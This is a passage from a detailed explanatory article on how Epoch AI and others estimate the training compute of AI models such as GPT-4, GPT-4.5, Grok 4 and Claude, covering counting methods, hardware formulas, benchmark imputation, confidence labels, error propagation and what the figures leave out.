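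Epoch AI's guide gives the wrong formula for convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image and are the main building blocks of older image-recognition networks. The formula should multiply the area of the image by the area of the filter, but it uses the area of the image twice. The older guide has the correct formula in its table and the wrong one in a worked example. For the example's 400 × 400 images and 5 × 5 filters, the wrong formula gives 1.0 × 10^12 FLOP per image, 6,400 times the correct figure of 1.6 × 10^8. The mistake doesn't affect language models, and a reviewer comparing an image model with others from the same year would probably have noticed an error that large.

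### Why Epoch AI prefers to count

Measuring the operations directly would avoid all these choices. Epoch AI tried this with profilers (programs that record what a chip does), including Nvidia's Nsight and the tools in the PyTorch software. Some measured the forward pass well, but none gave reliable results for a whole training run.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to calculating from hardware use, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. Counting also works for older research that doesn't mention the hardware. When Epoch AI tried both methods on a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It recommends using both where possible as a check.

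Counting also has drawbacks, as Sevilla and colleagues warned. It becomes more tedious and difficult as models grow more complex, and it requires details of the training process that aren't always available. The hardware method works for any design, so it is useful for unusual models and for cases like ImageGPT, where the developer gives the chip-time. For an ordinary language model, the 6ND rule removes most of the tedium because it requires only the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, though many leading developers no longer publish either number.

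## How is it estimated when the developer publishes little?

When a developer publishes neither the number of active parameters nor the number of tokens, outsiders have to use other evidence, such as a leak about the hardware, a remark about cost or a comparison with an earlier model. Sometimes they have only the model's test scores. Epoch AI gives many of these estimates its lowest confidence label, Speculative. It also uses that label when a developer's statements, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, fit a wide range of values.

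Estimates made with the standard 6ND formula can also rest on guesses. For Doubao-pro, a language model that the Chinese company ByteDance released in October 2024, *Compute-intensive models*, a copy of Epoch AI's records from early 2025, gives 500 billion parameters and 8.35 trillion tokens. The parameter count comes from a post on Xueqiu, a Chinese website for investors. The token count starts from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used only a tenth of it. Epoch AI assumed that this tenth was all text and converted it at 167 million tokens per gigabyte. The formula then gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP classed this estimate as "high-precision", although the record itself had the Speculative label.

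### GPT-4: second-hand reports about hardware

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or hardware when it released the model in March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports, which put the hardware at about 25,000 A100 chips. At Epoch AI, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, cites reports of 33% utilization. The hardware formula then reproduces Epoch AI's figure:

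25,000 chips × (95 × 86,400) seconds × (312 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting gives nearly the same answer. According to other reports that tmychow cites, GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI attributes the token count to online sources such as SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, and OpenAI has never confirmed it. If the hardware details came from the same leak, as seems likely, the agreement between the two calculations shows only that the leaked figures are consistent with each other.

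Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. These bounds are within a factor of two or three of the central estimate, far narrower than the factor of about 30 allowed under the Speculative label, which also covers the record's rougher guess at dataset size. Even this narrower interval extends below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Errors in the GPT-4 estimate spread to other models, because developers like to compare their models with GPT-4. For instance, Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI at first raised this to 10^25, reasoning that the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which Inflection AI had reported 10^25. A later Epoch AI table lists 8.0 × 10^24. The model went from just reaching the threshold to falling short of it, although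 neither version mentions new information from Inflection AI about the training run.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a remark about cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which is enough to estimate a rough range for its training compute. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the hardware formula converts those into operations.

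Epoch AI uses a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for an H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At the low end, $30 million at $3 an hour buys 10 million chip-hours. With 30% utilization:

10^7 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.30 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At the high end, $60 million at $1.50 an hour buys 40 million chip-hours, which at 50% utilization gives 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, the high end doubles to 1.4 × 10^26. The estimate for the model based on the remark is therefore roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is based on the price of rented H100s, but Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, whose price per operation may differ.

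Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute from its test scores, at 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025 and 2.7 × 10^25 in the later table. Both estimates are well inside the range. Amodei also denied that training had involved a larger or more expensive model. Without that denial, the cost might have left out a larger model that Anthropic used to produce training data.

For the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated training compute from cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 3.35 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the geometric mean of the two ends. Despite its three digits, this figure is no more precise than the cost description it was based on.

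### Grok 3 and Grok 4: statements about scale-up

xAI indicated that Grok 2 had used more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok 3 had used around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Starting from its GPT-4 figure, Epoch AI put Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by 15 gives 4.4 × 10^26 for Grok 3. Epoch AI also considered how long xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s had been training, and settled on 4.6 × 10^26.

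Elon Musk gave the multiple as 15, while a team member reportedly said 10, which would put Grok 3's training compute at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate to 3.5 × 10^26. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need 136 days to reach the earlier estimate and 102 to reach the newer one. The cluster's first 100,000 chips were reportedly ready in early September 2024 and pre-training was over by January, so the newer estimate fits this timeline more easily.

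For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It arrived at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI separately estimates 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. These figures are hard to reconcile. With 16-bit numbers, the most that the chips could have done in that time is:

246 × 10^6 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) FLOP/s = 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP

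Training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore mean a utilization of 57%, above the usual 30–50%. Epoch AI cautions that both estimates are significantly uncertain and rest largely on public statements from xAI, which are "often vague". If xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, the utilization would be an unremarkable 28%.

The chip-hours may also be too low. At 40% utilization, 246 million H100-hours give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's newer figure for Grok 3. The match may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if the chip-hours covered only the pre-training that the two models share and left out Grok 4's much longer reinforcement learning. In that case, Epoch AI's estimates of Grok 4's cost, electricity and water use would also be too low, because they are all calculated from the chip-hours.

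The amount of compute that reinforcement learning adds is disputed. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's statement that it used ten times as much compute for this phase as it had for Grok 3. A slide at the launch seemed to show that the phase was as large as pre-training, but it was unclear whether the slide compared operations or chip time. The two measures differ greatly because generating attempts uses chips inefficiently. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory but do little arithmetic with them.

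When estimating costs at two Chinese developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, although their appendix gives 1–10% for the latter. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning does about half as much arithmetic as an hour of pre-training. With the appendix's range, it does about a fifth as much.

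Some outside estimates of Grok 4's training compute are lower than Epoch AI's because they assume that chips do less computation per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. They start with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and assume that reinforcement learning took about as much chip time but ran at a third to a fifth of the pre-training rate, which gives a total of 3.6 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is also possible with the same split of chip time. It would require 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and a utilization of about 17% in reinforcement learning, which is near the top of Denain and Wu's main range.

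### Working backwards from test scores

For several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Epoch AI had little to go on except how well they performed. It used benchmark imputation, which infers a model's training compute from its scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. The method has four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for the models with known compute and for those without.
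2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to training compute. Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off as they approach the maximum.
3. Read each curve backwards, from the unknown model's score to the amount of compute that would normally produce it.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks, and combine it with any other evidence about the developer's resources.

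A simple version of the curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives:

x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k

Suppose m is 24 and k is 2 for some benchmark. A score of 50% then implies 10^24 FLOP, and 52% implies 1.1 × 10^24, about 10% more. The curve is much flatter near the top. A score of 95% implies 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and 97% implies 5.5 × 10^25, so a two-point difference there almost doubles the estimate. Benchmarks on which the best models score close to 100% are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

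The choice of reference models also matters. Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models would overestimate the compute used to train a new one. When Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the leading models of 2024, it used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew. It refitted the curves without those models, then estimated their compute from their scores. In one round, it left out three Llama 3 models together.

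| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
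| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no information about training, but the average comes from only seven comparisons, and the estimate was too high in five of them.

The method's main weakness is that it overestimates the compute of efficiently trained models, because a high score can come from either an efficient training run or a large one. DeepSeek-V2, which scored well for the compute it used, was the worst case in the test. The method would also overestimate compute for a closed developer with unpublished improvements, but the test can't show by how much, because it includes only models with known compute. Epoch AI therefore gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google had released it later than the other models, so better algorithms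 would probably have made its compute look larger than it was.

Epoch AI also does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models do extra computation while they work on an answer, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. The mid-2025 list gives only a probable lower bound of 10^25 FLOP for their training compute, since OpenAI had likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o had taken between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that a reasoning model added 1% to 30% to its base model's compute. On those assumptions, a reasoning model based on GPT-4o would total between 1.0 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

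Imputed compute values are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because plotting scores against them mostly reproduces the curve used to impute them. They would also distort an analysis of algorithmic progress, because a model that used compute more efficiently would be recorded as having used more compute than it did. Epoch AI records the estimation method in a separate field, so researchers can filter these models out.

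Video generators lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them by user preference. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute Epoch AI described as slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Because OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had plenty of chips, Epoch AI judged that both models had probably exceeded that amount. But its later table lists Movie Gen Video at only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is the right figure for the comparison, the viewers' preference is much weaker evidence that Sora and Veo 2 passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that a later version of Sora, Sora Turbo, used between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

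### GPT-4.5: when the methods disagree

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and benchmark imputation put its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware evidence points to a good deal more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The number of chips came from a third-party estimate and satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and the dates from a judgement that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. With utilization of 30% at the low end and 50% at the high end:

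| | Chips | Days | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 90 | 30% | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Middle | 63,000 | 122 | 40% | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| High | 100,000 | 165 | 50% | 7 × 10^26 |

Even the lowest of these is above the imputed value. It is also an unlikely combination, since Epoch AI put the chance of fewer than 40,000 chips at only one in ten, and gave the same chance for a duration under 90 days.

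OpenAI may have used more than the Arizona site to train GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute the model needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to train across several. Counting the chips at only one site could therefore give too low a figure, though training across sites may also have reduced utilization.

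Prices suggest that the imputed figure is too low as well. According to Lockwood, OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, probably because the model was so much larger. Yet imputation put GPT-4.5's training compute at only 1.7 times GPT-4o's.

Part of the problem is that GPT-4.5 was outside the range in which Epoch AI had tested the method. The largest model in those tests had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The choice of reference models also mattered. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored as well as the trend predicted for ten times GPT-4's compute, or better. Using tmychow's own figure for GPT-4, that implies at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used the same kind of evidence, but its stricter choice of reference models led to an estimate a quarter as large.

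Epoch AI's later table lists 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. This is near the middle of the hardware range and more than three times the imputed value. It is also exactly ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. If Epoch AI obtained it from that ratio, any error in the GPT-4 estimate would cause the same percentage error in the GPT-4.5 estimate.

### GPT-5: a ranking without a figure

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI considers the claim in the title very likely but gives no compute figure for GPT-5. Its argument is mostly about what OpenAI could gain from different kinds of training.

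Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten and still get the same performance. In its illustrative example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. Epoch AI estimates in a footnote that GPT-4.5 actually cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million.

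Epoch AI thinks that applying the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too long. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs suitable tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI probably took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could in the time available.

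This shows that OpenAI had the means and a motive to use less compute, which is not direct evidence that it did. Epoch AI acknowledges that the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. But ranking the two models by compute requires less precision than estimating how much each used. If the true difference is close to tenfold, GPT-4.5 would still rank higher even if each estimate were off by a factor of two or three. The claim covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

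If Epoch AI is right, higher scores no longer reliably indicate more training compute. Conversely, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A few months before the GPT-5 article, Epoch AI cited GPT-4.1's better performance than GPT-4.5 as a reason to think that GPT-4.1 had used more than 10^25 FLOP. That reason now looks weak, though the conclusion may well be correct, since the threshold is low compared with GPT-4.5's compute.

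### The leading models of 2026

Epoch AI already had little evidence for estimating the training compute of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 was the larger model in the new family. This gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI recorded an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, labeled "Speculative". Its later table of notable models has no compute figure for Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.

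In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, so it had published no higher estimate for any model released in the fourteen months since. Outsiders can calculate training compute from published details for some 2026 models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 10^25 FLOP) and Beam (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP), but these are open models that used far less compute than Grok 4.

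A lack of reliable compute estimates has already hindered attempts to explain recent progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the model's unusually large jump in capability came from a larger training run. Leaked information placed the model in a new tier above Opus, which would be consistent with a larger run. But the analyst could not find reliable compute estimates for recent models, and so left the question open.

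Independent writers have also published estimates. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, "probably Mythos 5" and possibly GPT-5.5. A run of that size was feasible. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total. But capacity sets only an upper limit. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, OpenAI chose a smaller run than its chips allowed.

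Other estimates start from the machines that will run the finished model. In the discussion under *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, a commenter reasons that OpenAI would probably serve a model code-named Spud from racks of Nvidia chips with 14 or 20 terabytes of fast memory. The commenter infers that Spud might have 6 to 7 trillion total parameters, or 12 to 15 trillion if OpenAI stored them as 4-bit numbers. Assuming that about one in eight is active, as in GPT-4, the commenter gets roughly 800 billion active parameters. Another participant objects that open models have become much sparser, with about one in 30 parameters active in Moonshot's Kimi K2. At that ratio, Spud would have about 220 billion active parameters, and the estimate of its training compute would fall by almost a factor of four for the same number of training tokens.

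The number of tokens is even less certain. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they only have to say which size band the data falls in. Maynard compared 11 of these summaries and found GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the top band, for more than 10 trillion text tokens, along with an open model that has only three billion parameters. Training a model with 220 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the forum estimate for the largest models of 2026.

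## How large are the errors, and what does the figure leave out?

Epoch AI gives most of its records a confidence label, which indicates how far the figures could be from the truth. Since June 2024, each label has stood for a 90% interval, so Epoch AI expects the true value to be inside the stated range nine times out of ten. The dataset's main page describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", but under the 90% definition, one Confident figure in ten could be further off than that.

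| Label | Range for 90% of cases | Range for half of cases | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | within 1.6 times | Published figures, or one assumption about utilization |
| Likely | within 10 times | within 2.6 times | Several missing details |
| Speculative | within 31 times | within 4.1 times | Plausible ranges for the chips and the training time |

The third column, which does not come from Epoch AI, gives an idea of the typical error rather than the worst plausible one. It assumes that the errors, measured in orders of magnitude, follow a bell curve.

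Staff choose a label by considering which parts of an estimate are uncertain and by how much. A record is Confident if the developer reported everything or if staff could calculate the figure without assumptions. It is also Confident if they had to guess only the utilization, because Epoch AI takes the usual range for language models to be 30–50%. If the true value is in that range, an estimate that assumes 40% is at most a third too high. Missing details like MedBERT's, which could change its figure by a factor of four, can move a record down to Likely. GPT-4 is Speculative because even its chips and training time come from second-hand reports.

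The utilization rule looks too generous for some recent models. Reflection's Beam averaged only 14% of its chips' peak speed across all of pre-training, counting lost time. An outsider who assumed 40% would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 2.9, barely inside the Confident range, and assuming 50% would have put the estimate outside that range. Denain and Wu chose their lower range of 15–35% for two Chinese developers because the H800 chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips.

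### Has anyone tested the labels?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often the true figure falls within Epoch AI's stated range. Such a test could take the estimates Epoch AI made before a developer disclosed the real figure, and count how many of the ranges contained it. Epoch AI's changelog records the new definition adopted in 2024 but no such comparison. The only error rate in the documentation is for number formats, which a language model assigns automatically. Those assignments were wrong for 4% of the 192 models that Epoch AI used to check them.

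Suitable cases are rare because a developer that withholds training details at release has little reason to publish them later. xAI did disclose that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, but calculating their training compute also requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

Epoch AI's trial of benchmark imputation on seven models with known compute is the closest thing to a test. Five estimates were within a factor of three and all were within a factor of five, which would fit the Likely label. But the trial covered only one method and models with published details.

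Epoch AI's revisions are weaker evidence. Epoch more than tripled its figure for GPT-4.5, cut Movie Gen Video's to about a sixth of the original and lowered Grok 3's by a quarter. All three changes are well inside the Speculative range, and two are outside the Confident range. But a revised estimate can still be wrong, so the labels are best read as the staff's judgement rather than measured error rates.

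### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Independent errors partly cancel out when figures for many models are averaged, because some are too high and others too low. The uncertainty of the average, in orders of magnitude, is the uncertainty of a single figure divided by the square root of the number of models. For 100 models with the Likely label, an uncertainty of one order of magnitude per figure becomes a tenth of an order for the average, or a factor of 1.26.

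Averaging over many models doesn't reduce an error that all the estimates share. If an estimator assumes 40% utilization for every model and the truth is 20%, every figure is twice as high as it should be, and so is their average. Denain and Wu allowed for this when they estimated the total cost of each company's training runs. In each of their 50,000 simulations, they drew one chip price and one utilization rate for all the models. If they had drawn separate values for each model, the errors would have partly canceled and the range for the total would have been too narrow.

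A shared error affects the growth rate only if it changes over time, because a constant error multiplies the early and late figures equally. Suppose hardware-based estimates assume 40% utilization throughout, which was right in 2020, but actual utilization fell steadily to 20% by 2026. The estimates would then overstate the annual growth factor by 12%, so true growth of 4.4 times a year would appear as 4.9. Counting operations avoids this problem, but outsiders often can't do that for the leading closed models.

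For a pair of models, the yearly growth factor is:

growth = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years)

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26. That is 23.8 times as much in 2.33 years, or growth of 3.9 times a year. The result depends heavily on how far the figures can be trusted:

| Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|
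| Both figures are right | 3.9 |
| Grok 4's figure is wrong by up to 3 times | 2.4 to 6.2 |
| The same, with GPT-4's own 90% interval added | 2.1 to 7.0 |
| Grok 4's figure is wrong by up to 31 times | 0.9 to 17 |

Three more years of growth would multiply compute by 14 at the low rate in the second row and by about 240 at the high rate. The last row, which applies the full Speculative range to Grok 4, is consistent even with a slight decline in compute.

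The third row assumes that the two errors are independent, which is only partly true. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure on Grok 3, and its Grok 3 figure on comparisons that led back to GPT-4. If the GPT-4 figure is too low, the Grok 4 figure is probably too low as well, so the growth rate between them is less affected than the table suggests.

Longer periods and larger samples make a growth rate much more robust. A threefold error at one end of a ten-year period changes the yearly rate by only 12%. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6. The estimate draws on many models since 2020, so one bad figure can't change it much. But if the interval comes from the scatter of the models around the trend line, as such intervals usually do, it doesn't cover errors that the models' figures share. The newest models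 also strongly influence the slope, and many of the most speculative figures are for these models.

### What counts as training compute

Readers need to know what even a precise figure includes, and Epoch AI's rules are unclear on several points. One is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. Epoch AI defines training compute as "pretrain + finetune" in its list of fields. It says in its estimation guide that the total includes compute for any pretrained base model, but that fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. The two statements are compatible if the separate column repeats part of the total, but someone filling in a record could also take the guide to mean that fine-tuning belongs only in the separate column.

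That column has a value for 260 models, although Epoch AI lists a base model for 709. Whether a training phase counts as fine-tuning can depend on what the developer calls it.

When a fine-tuned model's training compute includes its base model's, the figure can be far higher than the compute its developer used. If a small company used 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, its model would have a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it from Meta's training run. This figure fairly describes the work behind the model but not the company's resources. Anyone who adds up the column by company or country will count Meta's run again for every model built on Llama 3.1 405B. Denain and Wu counted each base model once when they added up training costs.

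Reinforcement learning is a larger gap. Epoch AI mentions it in the definition of training time, which covers every phase, but gives no rule for including it in training compute. Whether an estimate includes it can therefore depend on the method. Multiplying active parameters by pre-training tokens leaves it out, while multiplying the number of chips by the whole training time includes it but usually assumes too high a utilization for that phase.

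Counting operations gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam. Reinforcement learning took about 2.2 times as much chip-time as pre-training, so applying the pre-training utilization to both phases would give about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's total is above the first figure and almost certainly below the second, a range that includes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

It is also unclear whether training compute includes generating the model's practice attempts. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six. A developer that discards nine attempts for every one it trains on therefore uses 20 operations on generation for every six on learning. An estimate that covers only the learning would leave out more than three-quarters of the phase's compute.

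The same question arises for synthetic data, training text that another model wrote. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on those tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23. Denain and Wu treat the compute used to write the text as research and development outside the final training run, while Epoch AI's database rules don't mention it.

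Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, also makes it unclear whose training compute should include the work of producing those outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's chips produced those answers as part of serving customers, so the compute would probably not be counted in either company's training total.

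When a developer fine-tunes a large open model, the recorded figure for the new model includes all the compute used to train the original. If the developer instead trains a new small model on the large model's answers, the record may include only the small training run, even though the new model owes much of its ability to the large one.

Epoch AI counts every operation equally, regardless of number format, and includes integer operations for some old models that used them. This keeps the calculation simple but makes compute a less exact guide to hardware and cost. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the same H100s, with the same training time and utilization, would appear to have doubled its training compute.

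Most of these gaps mattered little while post-training was about 1% of the total. Even omitting 30%, the most Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models, causes a smaller error than many errors in utilization do. But reinforcement learning took more chip-time than pre-training for Beam, and perhaps about as much for Grok 4.

The omission can also distort the trend. If the recorded figures covered nearly all of a model's training compute in 2023 but only half of it in 2026, they would understate the annual growth factor by about a fifth.

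### How much of a developer's compute goes into the final run

The database leaves out experiments, abandoned models and tests of new methods, and these take up most of a developer's research budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The final training runs of the models it released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost roughly a tenth of that.

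The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If it were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall to 8%, so this guess matters little. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

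The cost of GPT-4.5 matters more because it makes up four-fifths of the estimated cost of all the final runs. It comes to about $390 million, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, training time and price per chip-hour. Final runs would still be a minority of the budget if GPT-4.5 had cost half as much (about 6%) or twice as much (about 17%).

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared each company's spending over a year with the cost of the models it released one quarter later:

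| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator Hailuo 02, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is slightly too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's true share may be lower than the table shows, because its filing covers only rented computing power and the company also owns some equipment.

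MiniMax's higher share would fit the idea that followers can copy what works and skip many of the leaders' experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which doesn't fit. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable given that it covers three companies. Epoch AI has also broken down Anthropic's spending, but its categories don't separate final training runs from other research.

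These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments, while developers work hard to keep them busy in a final run. If final runs take 10% of the money and achieve twice the utilization of everything else, they account for 18% of the operations.

The Chinese filings also provide a loose check on Epoch AI's compute figures, which Denain and Wu used for most of the models. If those figures were more than about four times too low for MiniMax, or eight times too low for Z.ai, the final runs would have cost more than the companies' entire research compute budgets.

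### Should the figure cover all of development?

One practical reason to count only the final run is that developers rarely report how much compute their experiments used. Another is that a final run belongs to one model, while an experiment in 2024 may have influenced five later models, and any way of dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary. Developers often report emissions for the last training experiment only, too, and *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation for Computing* (2024) notes that this is helpful for comparing models.

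The argument for counting all development compute is that the final run alone is a poor measure of what it takes to build a frontier model. A newcomer with only enough compute for GPT-4.5's final run would not have known which run to do. The ratio of total development compute to final-run compute also varies. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, a chart of final runs would show a decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though OpenAI's total development compute had probably grown.

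The better count depends on what someone wants to know. The final run is closer to what a competitor would need to copy a model once the method is known, and Denain and Wu stress that copying could cost a fraction of what the original did. Total development compute is a better guide to who can be first. For a database of individual models, the final run is the sensible choice because estimates of total development compute would mostly be guesses. But counting only the final run leaves out work done specifically for one model, such as generating its synthetic data, even though that work is easy to attribute. A developer can therefore lower the recorded figure by moving compute from training to data generation.

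### Why two estimates of Grok 4's emissions differ

Errors and omissions in the training figures carry over into anything calculated from them. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons of CO2-equivalent, while Epoch AI puts them at about 150,000. Both estimates seem to start from the same 246 million chip-hours.

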